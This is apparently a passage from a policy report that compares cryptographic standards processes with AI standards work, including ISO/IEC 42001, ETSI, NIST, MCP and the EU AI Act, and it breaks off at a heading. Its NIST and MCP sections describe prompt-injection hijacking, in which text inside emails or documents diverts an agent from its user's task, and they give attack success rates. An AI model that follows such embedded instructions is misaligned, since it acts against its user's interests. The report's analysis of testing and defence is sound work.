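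| Ballot result | Countries in favour | Countries against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, late 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot narrowly passed because a two-thirds majority can count as consensus at this stage. The editors still could not settle the objections, and in April 2018 the working group voted to cancel the project, with 8 countries in favor, 4 against and 4 abstaining. The group said its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security, and nobody had broken either cipher in full.

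This is the clearest case of consensus rules blocking a distrusted proposal, and it took three and a half years. But the same organisation, under the same rules, had approved Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005. The outcome differed mainly because the delegates had reason by 2014 to demand evidence from the NSA, and had enough expertise to check it. On the first ballot, 26 countries abstained, more than voted for and against combined.

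The refusal was also incomplete. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, the chips that identify goods in shops and warehouses. A different ISO committee handles those tags. A proposal that fails in one forum can succeed in another, as also happens in the next case.

### TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections between browsers and websites. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains it through working groups that work mostly on public mailing lists. The IETF has no members, fees or formal votes, and each group's chairs decide when it has reached "rough consensus", which doesn't require everyone to agree.

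That openness had not been enough to secure earlier versions. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, went through the same kind of process, but between 2011 and 2015 researchers published a series of attacks on TLS, mostly on old options that browsers and servers still supported. When the working group started on TLS 1.3 in 2014, it began asking academics to analyse the drafts before publication, and it deleted most of the old options instead of discouraging them.

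In 2016 a team that included Cas Cremers modelled a draft of TLS in the Tamarin program and found that one proposed option could let an attacker impersonate a user. The working group corrected the draft. Cremers later worked on 5G authentication and told SA3 about a problem before launch, but SA3 published its final text without a fix. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a weakness in a rare TLS configuration that the earlier models had not covered.

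Removing options from TLS 1.3 caused more trouble. One of them was an old form of key exchange that let anyone with a server's long-term key decrypt all its recorded traffic. Banks used it to inspect traffic inside their own data centres, and in 2016 their representatives asked the IETF's TLS working group to keep it. The group refused. In 2018 ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 that restored this ability, then renamed the variant after the IETF objected to the use of the TLS name.

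Existing network equipment then delayed TLS 1.3. Companies and schools install devices that inspect or filter traffic, and some of these cut off any connection they didn't recognise, although the TLS standard required them to tolerate newer versions. Google switched on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in February 2017 and had to switch it off. After months of experiments, the group made the opening messages of TLS 1.3 look like those of a resumed TLS 1.2 session. It published the standard in August 2018, after 28 drafts and more than four years.

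Old versions of TLS also stayed in use. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that its revised guidance would generally stop allowing TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999, and TLS 1.1.

### One lock or two

A dispute about quantum computers, which could one day break the elliptic-curve key exchange that TLS uses, has strained the IETF's openness. The replacement for that key exchange, ML-KEM, came from another open NIST contest. The contest exposed weak entries, including SIKE, one of the remaining candidates in 2022, when researchers broke it on an ordinary computer in about an hour.

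SIKE is also the best reason for caution about the rivals that succeeded, since it survived years of scrutiny before researchers broke it. Browsers therefore mostly use a hybrid, which runs ML-KEM and an elliptic curve together so that an attacker must break both. The IETF has approved hybrids for TLS as a proposed standard and marked the main one as recommended. The dispute is over a second document, which covers using ML-KEM alone.

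Its opponents say that dropping the second protection gains almost nothing. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, says the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond. Sardar (2026), in *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, also prefers the hybrid until a quantum computer can break its older half. Bernstein, who designed the elliptic curve in the main hybrid, has opposed the document since the group adopted it in April 2025, and accuses the NSA of using it to promote weaker cryptography. The NSA's rules for national security systems require ML-KEM but not a second algorithm.

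Supporters answer that nobody is proposing to replace the hybrid. The document would be informational, and the registry entry would carry no recommendation. Dukhovni (2026), in the same discussion, argues that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable specification of how to use it. Huitema (2026), replying to Lee, accuses the critics of being misinformed or using "extreme debating tactics". Some of the demand comes from other standards bodies, including IEEE 802.11, which asked for publication, and 3GPP, which wanted stable references for its own quantum-resistant work.

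Software already implements the option, so the supporters' case is reasonable up to a point. However, many buyers will read any IETF document as an endorsement, whatever the option's status in the registry. GSM's history also weakens the supporters' case, because operators often left the weaker setting in place.

The procedure has become as contentious as the cryptography. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) traces three rounds of final comments. The first ended in December 2025 without consensus. In the second, held in February 2026, Bernstein counted 22 objectors, and Lee counted one more objector than supporters. After the third, in July, the chairs declared rough consensus, putting support at about seven in ten among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise.

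A European Commission official asked the chairs how they had arrived at that figure, and they declined to release any further analysis. Seven in ten is close to the 71% that 3GPP requires in a ballot, but 3GPP's rules specify whose votes count and how much. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer and faults only the counting. In October 2025, responding to an appeal that Bernstein had filed that August, the IETF's steering group, the IESG, had found no process failures by the officials who handled his complaint. In July 2026 it opened the document to comments from the whole IETF until 13 August.

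In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased AI models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's quantum-resistant standards. The companies told the US government but did not publish the details, so most participants in the argument cannot examine the findings. The NSA urged a faster move to the quantum-resistant algorithms.

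Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the advisory's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified a larger curve. If Valsorda is right, the elliptic curve in the main hybrid adds little protection, and using ML-KEM alone gives up less security than its critics feared. It would also show that mathematics experts have trusted for decades can fail without warning, which is why the critics wanted to combine two methods. A hybrid remains at least as hard to break as ML-KEM alone, so the news is a reason to deploy ML-KEM quickly but a poor reason to drop the elliptic curve.

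### What the better cases have in common

| Standard | Openness | Who found the problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEP | Published design, little expert review | An IEEE participant, then academics | About 3 years from break to full replacement |
| WPA3 | Public handshake, private choice and guidance | Academics | Patches within months, but some failed |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Published, with some NSA advice unrecorded | Committee participants, academics and Microsoft staff | About 7 years from the public demonstration to removal |
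| Simon and Speck | Published ciphers, incomplete rationale | ISO delegates objected; nobody broke them | Refused before adoption |
| TLS 1.3 | Public drafts and debate | Academics, during drafting | Main faults corrected before publication |

The mobile record looks fairly typical. Outsiders found most of the flaws in Wi-Fi too, and old equipment kept weak protections in use for years. Dual_EC_DRBG was withdrawn seven years after its weakness became public, about as long as it took to retire A5/2, even though NIST could withdraw its own standard without asking any operator to replace a base station.

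Publishing a design helps, as 3G's algorithms suggested, but it isn't enough, since WEP and Dual_EC_DRBG were both public and insecure. Results were better when qualified outsiders attacked a draft while its editors could still change it, as happened with AES and TLS 1.3. They were also better when proposers had to justify their designs. ISO's delegates rejected unbroken ciphers because the designers would not explain them, while NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG because nobody had proved that it contained a backdoor. Removing old options also seems to matter, since many attacks on earlier TLS versions depended on them.

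These cases do not prove that the process caused the results, because they are few and well known, and famous failures are easier to find than uneventful successes. TLS 1.3 came after the Snowden leaks, and its designers had better analysis tools than were available in 1997. A few companies also control most browsers and can update them within weeks, while mobile operators cannot update their customers' phones that quickly. Even if 3GPP had copied the IETF's process exactly, its result might have been slower and weaker.

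## 2021 to 2026: the AI standards being written

ETSI, ISO and NIST each approved at least one of the weakened algorithms of earlier decades, and all three now write standards for AI. Newer groups do too, including a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies the EU has asked to write the standards for its AI law.

These texts contain different kinds of requirements. Some are management-system rules, which govern how a company organises its work, for example by requiring it to assess risks before it releases a product. Others are security controls, which protect something specific, such as the files that hold a model's weights. A few are tests of behaviour, which measure what a model does, such as how often it helps with a request it should refuse. A company can meet the first two kinds of requirements and still release a model that gives dangerous advice. By late 2026 the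 standards bodies had finished a good deal of work on management, some on security and little on behaviour.

### Rules for the company

In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can add it fairly easily. A company that adopts it must write a policy on AI, assess the risks, consider how its systems might affect people and society, audit its own work and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the quality of data and what to tell users. The company can leave out a control if it records a reason.

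An outside auditor can then issue a certificate, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The certificate means that the auditor found the required procedures in place. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, because the standard sets no limits on what a model may do. Because the standard is so general, a hospital that buys an AI tool can use the same one as the company that built it, and the text doesn't become obsolete when a better model comes out. But the company decides for itself how much risk to accept.

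The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the requirement in the EU's AI Act that makers of some AI systems have a quality management system. It concluded that the two texts had "foundational differences" in how they define risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about the company's own profits. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the law's main concerns are health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants might be a small risk for the company that sells it but a serious one for the applicants.

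### Rules for protecting the model

ETSI published TS 104 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, in April 2025. The text came from a code of practice the UK government issued that January. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and assign separate duties to developers, operators and those who control the system's data. Developers must, for example, track and protect their models and data, check components from suppliers, and test a system's security before release. They must also publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, which 3GPP did not have until 2018.

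ETSI announced the successor, EN 304 223, in January 2026. It keeps the 13 principles but has a higher status, because national standards bodies vote on a European Standard and then adopt it as their own, while a technical specification needs only the approval of an ETSI committee. Neither text is a harmonised standard for the AI Act, because the Commission sent its request for those standards to CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows EN 304 223 in full therefore gains no presumption that it complies with the Act.

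The ETSI requirements are sensible, and most competent companies would accept them, but few contain a number. A 3GPP specification can require a 128-bit key because anyone can calculate how much computation it would take to search for the key. Nobody can yet calculate how much effort it would take to get past a model's safeguards, so a standard can require a developer to test them without specifying how much effort they must withstand.

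ISO's counterpart is ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems. It covers attacks such as tampering with training data, stealing a model and feeding it inputs designed to mislead it. SC 27, the committee whose cryptographers rejected Simon and Speck, is responsible for the standard. In 2025 the document was a draft international standard, the stage at which countries vote on the full text. It contains advice rather than requirements, so auditors will have little to certify even when it is final.

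The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also has a security committee, Study Group 17. The committee maintains X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use with TLS. Governments are the ITU's main members, and its recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law. By 2025 the committee had drafts under way on the security of AI, including AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using other software.

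NIST is adapting rules that US agencies already follow. In August 2025 it proposed versions of its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, which predates today's AI models, for five situations. These include companies developing AI, organisations using a single agent, and organisations using several agents together. Adapting the catalogue is more practical than writing a new standard because agencies already have staff who know it and auditors who check compliance with it.

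### Tests of what a model does

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, advises organisations to measure risks but lets them choose how. A companion document of July 2024 lists 12 risks of generative AI and about 200 actions to reduce them. Both are voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on how to run automated tests of language models and report the results. The guidance sets no pass mark, but it could make different companies' results comparable.

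An experiment by NIST's AI institute shows why it is difficult to set a pass mark. In January 2025 its staff tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against hijacking, in which text in an email or document diverts an agent from its user's task. The strongest attack in the public collection of tests they used succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest attack that the institute's testers devised succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate across the tasks they studied rose from 57% to 80%.

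This agent would have looked fairly safe under a standard that required agents to resist the public tests. Hijacking tests become easier to pass as developers learn what is in them, whereas a check for the A5/2 cipher in a phone gives the same result every year. Somebody has to keep writing new attacks, and the usual consensus process, with its rounds of comment, is too slow for that.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, tries to deal with this by keeping half of its test prompts secret. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on the half that is not secret. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for GSM's ciphers, because a developer who knew the prompts could train a model to handle them without making it safer in general.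 But outsiders cannot fully check whether the hidden prompts are any good. The benchmark grades a model mostly by comparing it with other models, so a good grade may only mean that its competitors are no better.

China has gone furthest in setting numerical thresholds. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee issued requirements for providers of generative AI, which it later turned into a national standard. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last rule is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The thresholds have no obvious scientific basis, and the list of unacceptable content includes political speech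 that other countries protect. Providers also write their own question banks, so they have some control over how hard the test is.

### Protocols for agents

AI agents need a way to connect to other software, and companies designed one themselves rather than wait for a standards body. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Developers can use it to write a single connection, such as to a calendar or a database, that works with many AI applications. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP within months. Its maintainers consider changes in public and published four versions in the first year. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the protocol to a new foundation that it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new foundation sits under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

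The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it. The maintainers added one in March 2025 and tightened it that June. This was much faster than the fix for GSM's one-way check, which had to wait for 3G. The new check was still optional in the November 2025 version. The specification also says that a person should be able to refuse an agent's actions but that the protocol cannot enforce this, so the developers of each application decide whether to include the safeguard.

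Checking identities would not stop hijacking. A model receives its user's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the documents those tools return as text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for a request from its user. A genuine email service with a valid login can deliver a malicious email. The maintainers can write rules about which sources an application should trust, but whether a model follows an instruction it should ignore depends on its training.

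In January 2026 NIST's AI institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it announced an initiative on standards for them. By the time the government began asking which rules agents needed, MCP had been out for more than a year and thousands of tools used it. NIST has been trying to shorten such delays with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that its staff write using public comments and then give to a standards body as a starting point.

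### Europe's request and its deadlines

The EU relies on AI standards more than any other jurisdiction. Since 1985 its product laws have usually set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this model for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in transport and surgical robots.

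CEN and CENELEC set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the law. The Commission sent the two bodies its formal request in May 2023, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025). The committee had to start writing the technical detail while politicians were still changing the law's requirements. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

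| Date | What was due or happened |
|---|---|
| 30 April 2025 | First deadline for the standards, missed |
| 31 August 2025 | Second deadline, missed |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk rules, postponed |
| 14 October 2026 | First harmonised standard takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

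In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. These problems were basic, which suggests that the committee was much more than two months behind. In the summer the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final law, but the committee missed the new deadline too.

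A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and then a formal vote. In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took the unusual step of letting the AI standards go straight to publication after a successful enquiry. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. These changes probably saved months, but skipping the vote took away national bodies' last chance to reject a text after seeing how the drafters had dealt with the comments.

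The Commission could also have written the rules itself. When harmonised standards are late or inadequate, the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", which have much the same legal effect. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but had no plans to adopt common specifications. It valued the consensus of industry and society that standards represent. The high-risk rules were then due to apply in less than six months, and no standard was finished.

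### The postponement

The EU's legislators postponed the rules instead. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have applied.

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. It argues that keeping the original date would have imposed unjustified costs on companies. Missing standards were therefore only part of the cause. Industry had also campaigned for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause.

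In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules until a fixed time after it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the actual dates. This was wise, because under the Commission's version the speed of a committee that AI companies sit on would have helped determine when the law began to bind them. That would have given some companies a reason to slow the work down, though nobody has shown that any did.

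The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers could similarly keep including A5/2 in phones built to 3GPP's older releases. Since companies update AI products much more often than phone hardware, many systems may lose the exemption quickly, depending on how regulators interpret "significant".

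The regulation gives the standards bodies more work too. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the text, the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. The drafters of a standard for AI in medical devices, for example, will need to build on the general AI standards, most of which do not yet exist. Under certain conditions, a high-risk system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

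### One standard of the ten subjects

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, a standard on quality management, in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July. Following a standard brings a presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, the decision to publish the reference to EN 18286 took effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was therefore slightly premature in calling it the first harmonised standard for the Act.

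EN 18286 specifies how the provider of a high-risk system should set up, run and maintain its quality management, including who is responsible for what, how to control the system over its life and which documents to keep. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a standard for companies, but its purpose is compliance with the Act. Other standards in the planned suite will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A provider can therefore already show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy, but there is no harmonised standard for how accurate the system should be or how to measure its accuracy.

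The standards arrive in this order partly by accident and partly because procedures are easier to agree on than measurements. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, wording should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should preferably apply to a product's design and properties rather than to the company that makes it. Quality management is an exception that the Act requires. For the remaining standards, the committee will have to write reproducible tests for qualities such as robustness, on which researchers do not agree.

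### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

None of this covers the models that worry many safety researchers most. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and stricter ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models too, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Both of its requests concerned high-risk systems. One good reason to wait was that JTC 21 was already late with its existing work. Another is that the methods for evaluating the most capable models change every few months.

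In place of the missing standard, there is a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the Code, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on successive drafts. The work took less than ten months, compared with more than three years for EN 18286, largely because the drafters did not need consensus and could overrule a company's objections.

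The chapter contains ten commitments. A company must write a framework that explains how it will identify and limit systemic risks, and must always consider four of them: loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and state what it will do when a model reaches it. Before it releases a model, it must evaluate the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and send a report to the Commission's AI Office.

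The chapter covers the model's behaviour as well as its security. A company needs safeguards that hold up when people try to get around them. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The company must specify which attackers its security should stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and protect the model's weights against them. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities by fixed deadlines.

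| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The chapter contains few numbers besides these deadlines. Each company chooses its own risk levels and decides what counts as acceptable, so two companies could follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models. The AI Office can question those choices, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law. This makes the Code stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, under which no regulator examines a company's reasoning, but the Code depends heavily on how well the AI Office does its job.

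Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. The preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and bring no presumption of conformity, although companies can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act.

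### Who sits on the committee

Private organisations write harmonised standards, which can determine what a law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. In May it asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was writing the standards on quality and risk management. In July, having received no answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. In August the Commission replied to the request, saying it did not hold the documents.

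The group's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose certain harmonised standards on toys, which until then people had to buy. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the openness the court required for finished standards should also apply to the process of writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance of interests.

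In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work closely and said that it did. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and it would assess each standard itself before giving it legal effect. It rejected the wider argument, saying that the 2024 ruling does not apply to drafts because they are not yet law. It also said that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright and whose members sell the standards. The Commission thought the rules for its own expert groups were unsuitable because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems and understand them best.

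Standards bodies can publish who attends, even though the concern about conflicts of interest is valid. 3GPP records which company submitted each paper and which one objected, and Ericsson and Huawei still come to its meetings. In CEN and CENELEC, a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes, and working documents should not leave the organisations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs them.

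The two sides also disagree about the committee's balance. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure and Corporate Europe Observatory's could both be right if consultants called themselves independent, or if the respondents were not typical. The results are on a platform closed to the public, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

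Influence also depends on more than the number of experts a group sends. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads Working Group 2, which wrote EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this work, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year on average and the unions' confederation €366,000, but that money covers all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process. A large technology company, by contrast, can assign an engineer to a committee for years.

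In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting in her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies.

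The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards and was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that openness matters in any procedure that shapes how EU law works, and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies for more of it. She also made a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore. Her decision does not establish that the committee is balanced, and the documents that could help to settle that question remain closed.

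### From six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one governing European standards. EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

The draft would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. It would let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and companies could use interim documents to show compliance while the full standard was being prepared. Organisations such as CEN and CENELEC would have stronger duties to involve small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and would face new transparency requirements. Finished standards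 that support EU law would be free to read.

The new target of four years would still be too long for AI. The Commission first gave JTC 21 less than two years, and EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the request to its legal effect, already less than the target. At the target speed, the other standards from the 2023 request would arrive in mid-2027, a few months before the first high-risk rules apply. The interim documents and the fallback would therefore probably help AI companies more than the shorter average time would.

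Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software. She argues that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, especially software, and expects open-source communities to benefit from easier access. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), an article sponsored by the small-business association SMEunited, warns that the proposal could reduce small businesses' role to supporting EU legislation, when they also need standards to compete. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text, and the rules for high-risk AI may well apply before it becomes law.

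## What the record predicts for AI standards

The table compares the main cases. Both counts of years start when someone first published the weakness or demonstrated it in public.

| Weakness, and year published | Who published it | Years to changed text | Years to changed devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP128-1, a SIM card algorithm (1998) | Outside researchers | Less than 1 | Not finished after nearly 28 |
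| A5/2, GSM's export cipher (1999) | Outside researchers | 5 for the newest phones, 8 for all new phones | More than 8 |
| A5/1, GSM's main cipher (1999) | Academics | About 2.5, to publish a replacement | Still in use after 26 |
| WEP, Wi-Fi encryption (2001) | Academics, after an insider's warning | 3 | 9, when the card industry banned it |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator (2007) | Microsoft staff, after others' warnings | 7 | Not known |
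| GEA-1, a mobile data cipher (2011) | Outside researchers | 2 | At least 7 |
| Tracking through 3G authentication errors (2012) | Academics | Not fixed after 13 | Not fixed |
| An option in a draft of TLS 1.3 (2016) | Academics | Fixed in the draft | None needed |
| No integrity check on 4G user data (2018) | Academics | 4, and only as an option | Depends on the operator |
| TEA1, a professional radio cipher (2023) | A security consultancy | None, since new ciphers came out 9 months earlier | Not finished after 2 |

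In seven of the ten cases, the standards body changed its text or published a replacement within four years. Updating devices took much longer. The TLS fault was the only one that never reached users, because academics found it while the working group was still drafting the standard. These counts make the standards bodies look better than they were, since some members had known about the ten missing key bits in A5/1 and the short key in TEA1 long before anyone published them.

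The five predictions below are inferences from these cases and from how standards bodies reach decisions. Nobody appears to have tested them on AI, whose standards are too new to have a comparable record. Some of the evidence and several of the objections come from published work by evaluators, academics and standards bodies.

### Prediction 1: the least willing powerful member sets the level

In a consensus process, a company that wants a stricter rule has to persuade the others, and any of them can block it by continuing to object. Most of the bargaining is therefore about how much the most reluctant participant will tolerate. GSM's key ended up far closer to the length the British reportedly wanted than to the one the experts had proposed. But a reluctant member has to attend to object. When 3GPP ended the requirement for A5/2 in its newest release, the operators that had no other cipher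 sent no delegate, and the change went through.

For AI, this means consensus standards will mostly require what the large developers already do. The first ones fit this prediction, since ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide how much risk to accept and ETSI's baseline requirements contain few numbers. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, and its drafters could overrule companies.

A recent agreement outside the standards bodies followed a similar pattern. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,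 considers it plausible that the programme OpenAI announced in November satisfies the Accord, but says it does not meet Altman's promise. The shared pledge was easier to keep than Altman's. This is weak evidence about AI standards, though, because it is a single example and the Accord isn't a consensus standard.

AI standards may be vague because nobody knows how to write precise ones, rather than out of reluctance to write them. A 3GPP delegate who wants a stronger cipher can point to a key length, but there is no accepted unit for how well a model resists manipulation. Other matters are easy to measure, such as how many employees can copy a model's weights or how long a company keeps its logs. If finished standards are vague on those too, reluctance is the better explanation.

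Delegates who want stricter security can also use a veto, as they did when they blocked Simon and Speck at ISO. But blocking a standard helps only when having no standard is safer than adopting the proposed one. If a technology is already on sale without rules, a failed standard leaves it that way, as the company most reluctant to accept rules wanted.

### Prediction 2: texts arrive after deployment

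Drafting, comment rounds and votes take years, while companies release AI models every few months. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years from the Commission's request, and agent developers had been using the Model Context Protocol for over a year before NIST asked the public how to secure agents.

Outside evaluators also wrote a usable standard before any formal standards body did. Transluce, one of the evaluators in OpenAI's programme, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. When OpenAI announced the programme, it told NPR that there were currently no standards for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). AEF-1 shows that this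 was not quite right.

A late standard is also likely to be weaker, because once a product is on sale, its maker has a financial reason to object to any rule the product would fail. No published study has measured this effect for AI.

Some people defend late standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* summarises a keynote from an AI workshop held by Study Group 17, the agency's security group. The speaker used the Cynefin framework, a management tool that sorts situations into chaotic, complex, complicated and clear. On this view, standards are premature in chaotic fields and somewhat early in complex ones. They become useful as a field moves from complex to complicated, and more effective as it moves from complicated to clear. The speaker placed AI agents between chaotic and complex, so detailed standards for them would come too soon. The speaker suggested agreeing on a general model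 first, as the ITU did forty years ago with a scheme that divides network communication into layers.

GSM's history partly supports this argument. Its designers settled on a one-way identity check when base stations were expensive, and 2G phones still have no way to recognise a false network. A detailed rule written for agents in 2026 could preserve a mistake in the same way. But the argument is weaker for simple obligations, such as keeping records of an agent's actions or accepting reports of flaws, because these don't depend on how the technology develops. Waiting also has a drawback, because the EU lets companies keep selling high-risk systems that were on the market before its rules apply.

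### Prediction 3: secret methods hide mistakes

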